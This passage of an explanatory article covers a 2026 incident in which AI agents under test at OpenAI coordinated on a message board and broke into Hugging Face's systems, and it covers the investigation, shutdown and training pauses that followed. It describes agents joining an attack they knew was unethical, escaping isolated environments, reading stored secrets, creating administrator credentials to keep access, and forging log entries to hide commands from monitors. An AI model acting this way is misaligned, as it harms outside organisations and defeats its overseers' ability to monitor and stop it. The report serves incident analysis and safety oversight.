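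The group soon developed its own authority to coordinate work. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and many of the agents it instructed passed work on to others. Agents could tell each other to hold or veto an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

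Agents also warned one another about interruptions. Their computing environments sometimes reset, and they posted automated logs of the resets to learn how to predict and trigger them. Safe interruptibility, as El Mhamdi and colleagues define it, wouldn't have prevented this, because it covers what agents learn from rewards and not what they tell each other.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent judged another's activity to be malicious and refused to take part. It is quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong.

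### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents had regained internet access, a monitor at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for security tools, and took control of a machine outside their isolated environments.

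Some of these agents had used a key that earlier agents left behind. The key let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed to, so deleting individual accounts wouldn't have kept them out.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and its records also showed OpenAI's server. Neither company had been able to identify the whole attack alone.

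That day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 parts of the server that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found and stopped one more version. An incomplete list of running models can therefore make a shutdown look finished while some are still running.

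OpenAI and Hugging Face could replace passwords and rebuild machines, but they couldn't undo the copying of data. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the tests.

### What the investigators couldn't reconstruct

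METR estimates that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the records had small gaps, partly because resets had erased recent activity. The data also left out some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false log entries, because agents had found a way to make their logs show one command while they ran another. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but a successful deception would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained access that might have let them edit it. METR thinks significant editing is unlikely but can't rule it out.

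The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

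A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and nobody has explained why. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that anyone's defences had worked.

OpenAI restricted access to the main model after the incident. This made the model safer, but it also meant the investigators couldn't question it or test how it behaved in other situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. OpenAI set the dates for this investigation and agreed the questions with the investigators. It could also remove confidential information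 from their report, though METR states that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Some tests, after the server failed | 5–6 July | 7 July |
| ExploitGym | 19–20 July | Still off in the August report |
| All training and use of the main model in the attack | 25 July | None announced in the August report |
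| Some training of its latest models | August | After two weeks, but 28 August for the largest run |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI used the August pause to move resources to safety work. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the largest run.

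In its August report, OpenAI claims that its improved monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. Under a new rule in the report, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI was also working on software that would stop a test if nobody answered the alert.

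On 20 September, another research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK reports that the complaint covers this incident as well as the July attack. California alleges that OpenAI detected the model's behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI had improved its central monitoring much more than its ability to stop an agent.

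OpenAI used the pause that followed to move training into environments without internet access, according to its 23 October post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also had teams of agents try to break out, and they escaped from their isolated environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be kept apart from. OpenAI says in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The word "trivially" matters because the agents in July had been willing to work on difficult routes for days.

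Outside checks were still incomplete when training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published the results of a separate review on 22 October, three weeks after the restart. The review found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
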